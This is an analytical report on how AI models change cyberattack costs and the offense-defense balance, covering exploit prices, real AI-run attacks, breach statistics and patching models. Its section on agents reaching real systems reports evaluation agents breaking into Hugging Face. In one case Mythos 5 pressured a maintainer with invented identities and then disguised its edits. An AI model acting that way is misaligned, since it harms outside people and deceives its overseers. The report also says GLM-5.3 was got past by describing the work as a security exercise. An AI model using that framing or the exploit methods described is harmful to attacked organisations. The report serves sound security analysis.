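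Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000. Yet in an Anthropic test that the French news site Le Fil IA reported in September 2026, a lighter version of GLM-5.3 assembled a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. These results seem to conflict, but the two tests probably involved different tasks. Assembling an attack from a suitable known flaw can be cheap even when finding a way into the current version is very expensive. In any case, the $20.40 figure is not the cost of breaking into an up-to-date copy of Chrome.

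### What a $2,000 exploit might cost a year later

None of these tests tracked the price of the same exploit over a year, so any forecast has to use a rate from something similar. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol roughly matched Mythos Preview with a third of the output tokens. At the same price per token, that saving would cut the cost of a $2,000 exploit to about $670. The tenfold fall that Xint measured would cut it to $200.

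Both changes happened within about three months, so the price could fall further than that by June 2027. But neither closely reflects the price of writing an exploit, because Xint measured only the search for a single flaw and OpenAI compared token counts rather than dollars.

The cost of building exploits could also fall more slowly than this, because Mozilla can fix flaws or add layers of protection, while a benchmark stays the same as models improve. Making models cheaper to run also doesn't lower the cost of skilled people's time, which probably mattered a good deal in the Firefox tests.

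As tokens get cheaper, attackers may keep spending $2,000 and use it to break harder targets, so the average price of an exploit might hardly move. A Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, measures models by how long their hardest hacking tasks would take a human expert. GPT-5.3 Codex handled tasks of about 3 hours with a budget of two million tokens, and tasks of about 10.5 hours with ten million.

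### What the prices leave out

The prices above leave out at least these costs of a real attack:

- finding organisations that run the vulnerable software and have something worth stealing;
- delivering the exploit, for instance by getting someone to open a web page;
- getting in to begin with, in the Windows tests, where the attacker already has an account on the machine;
- getting past the browser's outer protections, in the tests on Firefox's engine alone;
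- avoiding detection, and turning the access into money or intelligence.

The outer protections can be a serious obstacle. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes using Claude Mythos Preview to search for ways out of Firefox's sandbox. The developers let the model rewrite the code inside the sandbox, as if an attacker had already taken over that part of the browser. The model found some ways out, but it repeatedly failed against defences that Mozilla had added after earlier reports from human researchers.

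Detection is the least tested of these obstacles for an attacker. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which the British institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average. But the network had no defenders or security software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended company. The model got further when it could use more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million, so some later steps in an attack may get cheaper too.

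The low cost also depends on access to the model. In mid-2026 an ordinary criminal could not use Mythos Preview to build an exploit for $2,000, because Anthropic would not sell him access. Anthropic's public models were available, but with safeguards that the company had turned off for its own tests. Ament and colleagues met no such obstacle in October. They described their work to GLM-5.3 as a security exercise, and neither the model nor any of the companies hosting it refused.

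## Whether real attacks have grown with the capability

Criminals now use AI to build exploits and run attacks, and Google counted more exploited zero-days a month in 2026 than in 2025. It is harder to show that AI caused the increase, or that attackers are doing more damage than before. The data in the best-known annual survey of breaches end in October 2025, more than five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

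### Attacks by people using AI

Much of the evidence comes from AI companies. The security firm Recorded Future points out that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish reports on how hackers have misused their models. The companies can see what people ask their own models, but not what a criminal does with an open-weight model on his own computer, so these reports probably miss a lot of misuse.

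In 2025 attackers mostly used AI to save time. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes attackers becoming more productive in the last three months of 2025 by using AI to research targets, deceive people and write malware. Some cases were already more worrying. The November 2025 edition describes malware, used in real operations, that changed its behaviour as it ran. Chinese state-sponsored hackers also used Claude to automate most of an operation that year.

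In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. Several criminals had planned to use it against many targets at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular free tool for managing computers over the web, but the attacker first needed a valid password. Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped, partly because the script was full of tutorial-style comments and contained an invented severity score.

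Those clues are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. However, Google notes that the flaw was a logic error, a kind that fuzzers tend to miss and language models are good at spotting. Google did not think the criminals had used its own model, Gemini, and did not name another.

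The exploit may never have worked on a victim. Google thinks it may have prevented the attack by finding the flaw first and getting the vendor to act. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own mistakes probably hindered the attack.

Google also found state-linked groups using AI heavily, but did not attribute any finished zero-day exploit to AI in those cases. The North Korean group APT45 sent a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known vulnerabilities and check proofs of concept. A suspected Chinese group used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity company.

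By September Google was reporting that criminals were working faster. According to ITPro, one criminal broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and used it to run several AI agents. He planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login credentials in under six hours. Google had still not seen a fully autonomous attack on a real target.

It reported one in the November 2026 edition. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google's researchers named "exploit_agent". The system monitors widely used software for patches, compares the old code with the new (patch diffing), drafts an exploit and runs it, with no human involved at any stage of the break-in. Google found stolen data on the same server, and the victims appeared to be mainly French media, entertainment and education websites.

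The claim of full automation needs some care, because somebody built the system and gave it access to models, and the operator seems to have preferred French targets. Google bases its claim that the operator spoke Russian on comments in the code. But the incident is much firmer evidence than a laboratory test, because Google found the tool and the victims' data together.

The system attacked flaws that already had patches. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that Google thinks attackers may find this more efficient than searching for unknown flaws. The operator used both leading commercial models and models running on his own hardware, so losing a commercial account would have inconvenienced him but not necessarily stopped him. Google also says that such tools leave many traces, which for now makes them easier to detect.

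Other attackers automate only parts of their work. One used a free agent framework called CAIRN during a break-in at an American aerospace organisation. Another used a customised version of a similar tool, PentAGI, to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia between late August and early October.

### The count of exploited zero-days

Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026. The count was 11 per month earlier in the year and averaged eight per month in 2025. This is probably the best public sign that attacks have increased as models have become more capable.

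But Google's count covers only one month and includes only the attacks that somebody noticed. Defenders who use AI to examine suspicious activity may catch zero-days that they would have missed in 2025. The count also depends on how many flaws each attack uses. In late August, attackers combined two previously unknown flaws in PaperCut's print management software, which would account for two of the 22 if Google counts flaws separately.

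The total also doesn't show how many of the exploits involved AI. Each exploit counts once, whether it is used to attack one organisation or a thousand.

### What Verizon's figures measure

The telecoms company Verizon publishes a study of data breaches every year. In the 2026 edition, 31% of breaches began with someone exploiting a vulnerability (Verizon, 2026). For the first time in the study's 19 years, this was more common than getting in with stolen credentials, which accounted for 13% of breaches, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026).

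Mythos Preview can't have affected the 31% figure that people often cite in discussions of the model. The study covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), and Verizon says its data predates the latest frontier models.

The trend started even earlier. The share rose from 14% in the 2024 edition, according to Telecompetitor's *Verizon Data Breach Report*, to 20% in the 2025 edition, according to DomainTools. One of the main causes of the 2024 figure was a single campaign against MOVEit, a file-transfer program, so a few active criminals can change the result for a whole year.

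Verizon's researchers attribute the latest rise more to slow patching than to AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. The average time organisations took to patch grew by almost two weeks. Verizon gave AI a larger role in its press release, writing that attackers were using it to exploit known flaws in hours instead of months. Both explanations could be true, since slower patching and faster exploitation each lengthen the period in which an attack can succeed.

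The 31% is also a share of breaches, not a count, so it can rise even if the number of breaches that start with an exploit doesn't. Suppose 200 of 1,000 breaches in one year start with an exploit. If defenders prevent 355 of the other 800 the next year, and nothing else changes, exploits will account for 200 of the remaining 645 breaches, or 31%, up from 20%.

### How soon exploitation follows disclosure

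Figures on the time to exploitation also depend on what the researcher counts. Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, studied vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited in 2021 and 2022. Hive Security reports that the study found exploitation was most likely in the first month after a patch, when attackers exploited 29 N-days. The study left out flaws that nobody exploited, so it can't show what fraction of patches lead to attacks. It is still a useful baseline from before models could write serious exploits.

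The time to exploitation for the two PaperCut flaws depends on how it is measured. Attackers exploited the pair before disclosure, so one method gives a negative time. Riley reports that security researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, attackers began a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations, and they are believed to have used language models for their exploits.

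The four days probably matter most for most PaperCut customers. The first attackers had a secret to protect, so they had reason to choose their targets carefully, while the later campaign hit whoever had not yet patched. In one organisation, the intruders gained administrator control of the whole network within minutes of getting in. An organisation that patches once a month would have had little chance of installing the fix in time.

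PaperCut is one case, and people noticed it partly because it moved so fast. The number of published exploits is a poor substitute for broader data. After developers patched two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and Google thinks AI probably generated them. A researcher who measured the time from the patch to the first published "exploit" would report an alarming speed-up even if nobody had broken into anything. Measuring the time to the first working exploit or the first victim would be better.

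### AI agents that reached real systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations without being asked to. These incidents show that the models can attack live systems and that their testers contained them badly. They are not evidence that criminals want or use such agents, so they shouldn't be counted as criminal attacks.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided not to stop the evaluation. The agents also got into other companies' systems, including those of a customer of the cloud provider Modal Labs.

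Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own (Willison, 2026).

Later that month Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar problem. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of hacking exercises with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

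In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers and used several invented identities to pressure one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Judging by the ten runs, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 attempts, or about a fifth. This is not a reliable general rate, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI had also deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking and, in some runs, misconfigured the task so that it seemed impossible without going out of bounds. Some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they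 needed to solve the task properly.

AISI could not be sure when the agent understood that its targets were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. AISI also could not say how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July because general security monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Staff stopped everything within an hour. Limits on public sales would not have prevented this incident or the one at Hugging Face, because both happened while testers were running the models.

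### What Senator Warner said

On 11 June, the day before the Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Senator Mark Warner described what sounded like a far more serious break-in. Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a hearing that General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, had told him Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of models before release.

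Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that Warner was describing an internal test, in which government testers reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses. Some people on social media had taken him to mean that an AI had hacked the NSA. It is uncertain who ran the test, since TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* attributes it to Anthropic.

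The public has only Warner's account of what Rudd told him. The NSA has published no results, and no government agency has confirmed the claim, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. Nobody has disclosed which systems the testers tried or how far they got. It would also matter whether they started inside the network, what other tools they used, and whether anyone was trying to stop them.

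Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in The Economist, later wrote that it would be a mistake to take the remark literally. He thought the result "surely" depended on other tools and very particular conditions. That is a sensible guess, but "surely" suggests that he was inferring the conditions too.

There is no comparison with how long skilled people would have taken without Mythos. Saxe recalls that human testers got into his employers' networks alarmingly often, so a successful break-in alone would not show much. Warner's contrast between hours and weeks suggests a large gain in speed, and the head of the NSA is well placed to know. The remark justifies asking the NSA for its results, but it is not reliable enough to estimate what a criminal could do.

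### Whether the calm after GPT-5.5 is reassuring

People who doubt that these models are dangerous can cite GPT-5.5, which came close to Mythos Preview on some hacking tests. It went on sale to the public in the spring of 2026, and no catastrophe followed.

Supporters of restriction can answer that attacks take time to come to light. The incidents in Verizon's report were between about seven and eighteen months old when it was published. If Verizon keeps to its usual schedule, the first edition to cover the months after GPT-5.5's release will appear in spring 2027. Spies who steal documents also try to avoid being noticed. Google learned about exploit_agent from a server that its operator had left exposed, and a more careful operator might still be unknown.

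It is harder still to connect an attack with a particular model. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but found out whose it was because OpenAI came forward, which a criminal would have no reason to do. Recorded Future cites a single source who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos Preview. If the suspicion was right, an adversary may have had access to the restricted model without leaving any public trace.

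A catastrophe, such as criminals shutting down hundreds of hospitals, would have become public the same day despite these delays. More than six months without such an event is decent evidence that selling a model like GPT-5.5, with safeguards and monitoring, does not quickly lead to disaster. It is only weak evidence against a moderate rise in ordinary crime, because the delays can hide thefts and small break-ins.

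This is also weak evidence about stronger models, since GPT-5.5 exploited far fewer flaws than Mythos Preview in Lee and Brumley's browser test. GLM-5.3 is a better test of the sceptics' view because it can build complete exploits and nobody can monitor every copy, but it has not been available long enough to settle much.

### What would show that attackers have gained

The number of exploited flaws will probably rise whatever happens, because AI is helping people find and disclose more of them. A more convincing pattern would include most of these changes:

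- Exploits lead to more successful break-ins and larger losses, in a group of organisations that stays roughly the same from year to year.
- Attackers exploit a larger fraction of all newly patched flaws within a few days, and not just more flaws in total.
- Groups that used to rely on stolen passwords start using exploits that once required an expert.
- The increase begins after capable models become available, and organisations that patch at the same speed as before still suffer more break-ins.

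The last condition would help separate the effect of AI from the slow patching that Verizon's researchers blame. Google's August count fits the expected timing, but it doesn't measure losses or the fraction of patches that attackers exploit. If the count stays near 22 a month and the number of victims also rises, AI will be a likely explanation. If zero-days keep rising while losses stay flat, defenders may be catching more attacks, or attackers may be using their new exploits on low-value targets.

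## Who gains when discovery speeds up on both sides

Attackers and defenders can often use the same AI models, so when AI makes flaws easier to find, both sides find more of them. There is still too little data on real attacks to show who gains more. Several researchers have tried to work this out mathematically instead. Their answers depend mostly on how many flaws exist, how often both sides find the same ones, and how fast defenders fix them.

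### More effort on both sides

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when an attacker and a defender both put more effort into a conflict. A wall along half a border is not much use, because the attacker can go around it. Doubling its length closes the gap, so the second half is worth far more than the first. Cost was one reason France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of border fortifications, along the Belgian frontier. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France might have defended itself better in 1940 if both it and Germany had had twice the resources.

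They apply the same reasoning to zero-days. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each searching at random. The defender has then found a fraction D/N of all the flaws and, on average, the same fraction of the attacker's. The number of zero-days left to the attacker is

A × (N − D) / N

If the program has ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 zero-days. That number rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 0.9 at nine each and to zero at ten each. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker until each has found half the flaws, and helps the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

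Saxe points out that defenders have far more people and computing power. That advantage makes the attacker's early gain smaller but does not remove it. If the defender always finds twice as many flaws as the attacker, the same formula gives a peak of 1.25 zero-days instead of 2.5.

The formula rests on the strong assumptions that neither side's discoveries affect the other's, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that twice the effort finds twice as many flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the basic pattern holds under reasonable changes to these assumptions. But they expect defenders to win decisively in the long run only if defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than developers introduce new ones.

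They don't expect the pattern everywhere. A warship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptor missiles, and some interceptors always miss, so more missiles on both sides may favour the attacker indefinitely. The same would be true of software if defenders could never come close to finding every vulnerability.

The formula also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it. In the picture library story, the hospital remained exposed for more than three months after the researcher found the flaw.

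### What the attacker wants and how well the defender is organised

Counting flaws leaves out the attacker's goals. Slayton argues in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that any measure of the balance has to include both the value and the cost of an operation to each side. She also thinks organisational skill matters a great deal.

In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, a short version of her argument published by International Security, Slayton accepts that large, complicated systems help attackers. If flaws are scattered at random through a huge program, the defender is unlikely to find every one first. But she points out, as Saxe does, that defenders control their own code and systems, while attackers have only a few ways in. She attributes most of the attackers' apparent advantage to their simpler goals and to bad management by defenders.

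Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The attackers used four zero-days in Windows. She estimates that the operation probably cost them more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. The attackers spent heavily on learning how the Iranians ran their centrifuges, because engineers mostly knew this from experience and had never stored it on a computer. Cheaper zero-days would not have saved them that expense.

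A reviewer for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier, and finds the part of her argument about the skill of security professionals more useful. The objection is fair, because a gang that locks a hospital's records for ransom doesn't need the knowledge of centrifuges that Stuxnet required.

Slayton concludes that the balance is meaningful only for particular operations between particular adversaries. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, so one answer seems unlikely to hold for all of computing. Faster discovery could easily help Firefox, whose developers can ship a fix within days, and hurt a water plant that installs patches once a quarter.

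### Whether the flaws run out

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument, the defender wins by finding nearly every flaw, which is possible only if the supply of flaws is limited. Security experts have long disagreed about whether it is. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) quotes Dan Geer, who thought flaws were scarce enough for one buyer to corner the world market, and Bruce Schneier, who thought they were plentiful but unevenly distributed. The paper concludes that any modern software in use always contains more undiscovered flaws. Even if that is true, an attacker has a harder time when fewer flaws remain.

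*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) gives a simple way to track the number of hidden flaws. The number rises when developers introduce new flaws, and falls when somebody finds one or when developers unknowingly remove one by rewriting or retiring old code.

Suppose a company's software has 4,000 hidden flaws. Each week its developers add 40 and its testers find 1% of the hidden flaws, which is also 40, so the number hidden stays the same. Then an AI tool doubles the testers' speed, and they find 80 in the first week.

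Because the developers continue to add 40 flaws a week, the total falls only towards 2,000, where the 2% that the testers find each week equals the 40 added. If the developers stopped adding flaws, the testers would eventually find nearly all of them. Even so, the company ends up with half as many hidden flaws as before, and the surge in reports is temporary.

The inflow of new flaws matters as much as the speed of the search. If the company also checks its new code before release and halves the inflow to 20 a week, the total falls towards 1,000. If AI tools instead lead its developers to write twice as much code of the same quality, the total stays at 4,000 and the testers face 80 reports a week indefinitely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also mentions the possibility of using AI to rewrite large codebases more securely, which would remove some flaws before anyone found them.

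A limited supply of flaws doesn't always help the defender. An unsupported security camera gets no new code and so no new flaws, but nobody patches the existing ones, so finding more of them helps only attackers.

### When a fix disarms an attacker

Fixing a flaw hinders an attacker only if he already knows about it or would have found it. Eric Rescorla argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005) that this is rare. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's summary of his argument, defenders' searches for flaws hardly affect how many zero-days attackers can get. If he is right, more searching by both sides strongly favours attackers.

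The best-known evidence for his view comes from the think tank RAND. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, had rare access to records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. After a year, other people had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile. CyberScoop reports that the figure was 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, though about a quarter lasted less than a year and a half.

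Herr, Schneier and Morris found more overlap in *Taking Stock* (2017). They studied over 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL, and counted how often two separate parties reported the same one. The overall rate was 12.7%, and the rates for Chrome, Firefox and Android were 10.8%, 14% and 21.9%. An earlier version gave higher rates for the browsers, which they lowered after discovering that some of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's own automated testing or from one person reporting a flaw twice.

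Ablon and Bogart counted how often a secret flaw became public, while Herr and colleagues counted people who reported flaws to the software's maker. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that Ablon and Bogart's dataset is small and may be unusual, and that critics of government secrecy worry more about an adversary who finds the same flaw and tells nobody. Neither study could measure how much the flaws known to a defender overlap with those known to a criminal.

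Timing helps to reconcile them. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report. This may be partly because the companies fixed many flaws quickly, after which nobody could report them again. But people also look in the same places at the same time. Two teams found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years. A fix is therefore most likely to take a usable flaw away from an attacker who is searching now with similar methods, and less likely to take one away from a spy agency with an old collection of unusual flaws.

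AI could increase the overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that automated tools might find the same flaws as each other more often than people do, and calculated that this would favour defenders. Niels Provos used older models to rediscover bugs that Mythos Preview had found, which hints that Garfinkel and Dafoe were right.

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 100. If they search independently, the defender will find about ten of the attacker's flaws, and repairing them will leave the attacker about 90. If similar AI models lead both sides to the same places and half of the attacker's flaws are also on the defender's list, the repairs will leave him 50. If the lists are identical, they will leave him none. The attacker can use all 100 until the defender makes the repairs, so greater overlap increases both the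 value of each fix and the danger of delaying it.

### When reports arrive faster than fixes

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple estimate of that delay. Suppose reports arrive at an average rate of λ a week and a team can fix μ a week. If W is the average time from report to fix, about λW reports are open at any moment. A new report has to wait for those and then for its own fix, so W = (λW + 1)/μ. Rearranging gives

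W = 1/(μ − λ)

With 40 reports arriving each week and capacity to fix 50, the average time from report to fix is 1/10 of a week, or about half a working day. On average, four other reports are ahead of a new one.

If the reports double to 80 a week and the team still fixes 50, the formula no longer applies, because the backlog keeps growing by 30 a week. After 13 weeks it reaches about 390. If the team works through the reports in order, one that arrives then will wait almost eight weeks.

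| Reports a week | Fixes a week | Average time to fix | Reports open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 0.1 week | 4 |
| 48 | 50 | 0.5 week | 24 |
| 80 | 50 | keeps growing | 30 more each week |
| 80 | 90 | 0.1 week | 8 |
| 80 | 100 | 0.05 week | 4 |

Returning to the old delay takes 90 fixes a week, not 100, because the delay depends on the gap between how many reports the team can fix and how many it receives. This helps large teams slightly. But the team would first have to clear the 390 reports already waiting, which would take another 39 weeks. Delays can also grow sharply before a team is overloaded. An increase from 40 to 48 reports a week makes the average wait five times as long.

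Pesoli and colleagues warn that AI can multiply the reports sent to an open-source project without adding any money or people to deal with them. Some of those reports are false, but somebody still has to check them.

At the invented company with 4,000 hidden flaws, reports jump from 40 a week to 80, then slowly decline as the testers run out of flaws to find. If the company continues to fix 50 a week, its backlog reaches about 330 after 13 weeks, peaks at around 800 after 16 months, and takes nearly four years to clear.

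During this time, the total number of unfixed flaws, hidden and known, falls steadily because the company fixes 50 a week and adds 40. But an attacker whose search has also doubled in speed finds more flaws each week than before until the total has halved, which also takes about four years. After that, he finds about as many as before, but each stays secret for only half as long because the testers are faster too. With 90 fixes a week from the start, the company would have avoided the backlog and halved the total sooner.

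### How real repair work differs from the simple queue

The simple queue assumes that reports arrive at a steady average rate and that very long repairs are rare. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, checked these assumptions against 4,410 flaws that Google's automated testing found in 260 open-source projects between December 2016 and May 2024. Reports came in bursts, and surprisingly many flaws stayed open for a very long time. The average can therefore be half a day even when a few flaws go unfixed for years.

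Yun and colleagues closely matched the size of the real backlog with a more flexible queue model, but this is less impressive than it sounds because they split the history into about ten periods and fitted each one separately. In simulations using the same data, adjusting repair effort as the backlog changed cut the average number of open flaws by more than 90% without a larger budget.

Yun and colleagues used a simpler, invented example to study the effect of AI. At first, five flaws appear in each unit of time and attackers exploit 2.06 of them. When AI quadruples the rates of new flaws, attacks and repairs, attackers exploit 8.24 flaws per unit of time. When the repair rate stays the same but the other two quadruple, they exploit 13.23. Yun and colleagues conclude that defenders who merely match the attackers' acceleration may still suffer more exploits.

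That is true in their example, but only because they assume four times as many flaws appear. Attackers exploit about 41% of the flaws both before and after the matched speed-up. If the supply of flaws were limited, the same number of exploits would happen in a quarter of the time. The unmatched case is worse in a more important way, because the share they exploit rises to 66%.

Spare repair capacity made a large difference in another of their examples. When defenders could repair flaws exactly as fast as they appeared, attackers still exploited about 7 in every 100. When defenders had twice that capacity, attackers exploited fewer than one in 300.

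None of these exploit figures come from real attacks. The Google data record when a flaw was found and fixed, but not whether anyone exploited it.

### A simulated company network

A queue treats each flaw separately, but an intruder who gets into one machine can often reach others. Faghani's June 2026 simulation tries to include this spread by modelling 260 connected systems, each with hidden flaws and a limited repair rate, over 70 time steps. Faghani speeds up discovery by factors of up to ten and averages 24 runs for each setting.

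The simulation assumes that overloaded staff get worse at ranking reports, so serious flaws wait behind trivial ones. It also assumes that systems with more open flaws are easier to attack from a compromised neighbour. In the standard setting, one open flaw gives an intruder about 42% of the maximum advantage, and three give 81%. Faghani chose that setting because most organisations cannot measure it.

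Under these assumptions, faster discovery unsurprisingly leads to larger backlogs and more compromised systems. Faghani's condition for when a break-in spreads is more useful. As in an epidemic, the break-in stops spreading if staff isolate compromised systems faster than those systems compromise others. Each open flaw makes spreading easier. A company with a large backlog but a well-divided network might therefore be safer than one with a small backlog whose machines all trust the same central server.

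Faghani then compared some defences in a network built around a few highly connected systems, with discovery running at eight times its normal speed. Doubling the repair rate gave a risk score of 0.657, where lower is better. Segmentation, which means dividing the network so that an intruder can't move around easily, gave 0.828. Combining the two gave 0.623.

These results contradict Faghani's own text, which says that segmentation can reduce compromise more than faster repair in this kind of network. But they shouldn't settle the matter for real companies, few of which are compromised as fast as this network was. In all three cases, attackers compromised a fifth of it, weighted by importance, within three of the 70 time steps.

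### Why faster exploitation need not mean more exploits

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, October 2026) counts how many times attackers exploit each flaw before defenders fix it. Attackers find the flaw at random times, and each one attracts others while active, exploits the flaw once and then leaves. Meanwhile, the defender has to discover the flaw and send it through a repair queue like the one above.

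The number of attackers grows if they attract others faster than they leave. Cosandal and colleagues prove that the average number of exploits per flaw is finite only if this growth rate is lower than both the defender's discovery rate and the spare repair capacity (μ − λ in the simple queue). Otherwise, a few flaws that stay unfixed for a long time attract so many attackers that the average is infinite, even though most flaws cause little trouble.

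In Cosandal and colleagues' main example, the average is 34 exploits per flaw. They then double the rates at which attackers arrive and attract others, along with the speed at which the defender discovers and repairs flaws. The average becomes unlimited, because attackers multiply faster than the defender can discover flaws. They conclude that equal improvements on both sides can leave defenders much worse off.

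But they held two other rates fixed, the speed at which each attacker exploits a flaw and the rate at which new flaws appear. Their formula gives very different answers if those rates double too:

| What doubles | Growth in attackers | Discovery rate | Spare repair capacity | Average exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Attackers' arrival and attraction, discovery, repair | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | no limit |
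| The same, plus speed of exploitation | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | about 6.6 |
| Every rate, including new flaws | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |

Doubling the speed of exploitation reduces the average number of exploits from no limit to 6.6, because attackers who finish sooner have less time to attract others. Cosandal and colleagues discuss this effect, which appears only when each attacker attracts enough others. Otherwise, faster exploitation leads to more exploits. The effect also appears in a second version of their model, in which attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw and the average always has a limit.

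This is a useful warning against assuming that risk rises in proportion to the speed of exploitation. But it probably doesn't describe AI-run crime very well, because it depends on attackers leaving after a single exploit. The automated system that Google found in November could break into one website and move straight to the next.

The advice on spending depends less on how attackers behave. Cosandal and colleagues show that, for a fixed total of discovery speed and repair speed, a defender does best when the rate of discovery equals the spare repair capacity. A company with a long backlog would therefore gain little from buying another scanner.

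Nobody has tested either of these 2026 models against real attacks. Faghani describes the simulation as synthetic and suggests estimating its settings from company records, such as how quickly staff close repair tickets. Cosandal and colleagues compared their formulas with simulations of at least a million flaws, but those simulations followed the same assumptions, so the comparison checked only the algebra. Cosandal and colleagues also mention the PaperCut attacks, in which one attacker's AI agents compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries, but did not fit their model to those attacks. A proper test would need the dates when defenders found and fixed each of many flaws, and the date of every exploit in between. Open-source projects already publish many of the defenders' dates, but victims often don't know when an attacker got in or through which flaw.

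## Whether security policy should shift to rapid patching and disclosure

In the queue models, a defender can speed up repairs by spending more. In practice, repair speed also depends on release calendars, restarts, volunteers' free time and sometimes a regulator's approval. The benefit of faster patching therefore ranges from large to almost none, depending on the software.

### How long a machine stays exposed

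Start a clock when a fix first becomes visible to outsiders. If an attacker has a working exploit on day E and the machine's owner installs the fix on day I, the machine's exposure in days is

I − E, or zero if the owner installs the fix first.

WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released its fix, so an organisation that took a month to patch was already protected. The hospital in the picture library story, which needed two months, would have been exposed for about a day.

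Firefox now looks much worse by this measure, although it updates itself. In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, the median fix was public for 19 days before Mozilla released it, and Mythos Preview wrote its first exploit in just under an hour. Even a user who restarted the browser as soon as the update arrived would have been exposed to an attacker that fast for almost 19 days.

Mozilla's move to roughly weekly releases helps a lot. If developers publish fixes at random times during the week and each fix goes into the next release, the average wait is 3.5 days and the longest is seven. Shortening the wait by an hour makes little difference. A fix that misses a release because it needs more testing waits another week.

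The one-hour exploit worked only against Firefox's JavaScript engine. Epoch AI's researchers needed 12 to 48 hours per version to compromise the full browser. If an attacker needs 48 hours, fixes published in the last two days before a weekly release cause no exposure, and the average exposure falls to about 1.8 days. Mozilla would have to release every two days to bring that average to zero.

Microsoft publishes most Windows fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. Xiao and colleagues take their rollout times from Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, and they consider its rollout fairly fast. The service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices, and it forces a restart on day 11. They calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight of its Windows exploits before any of those devices received the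 update.

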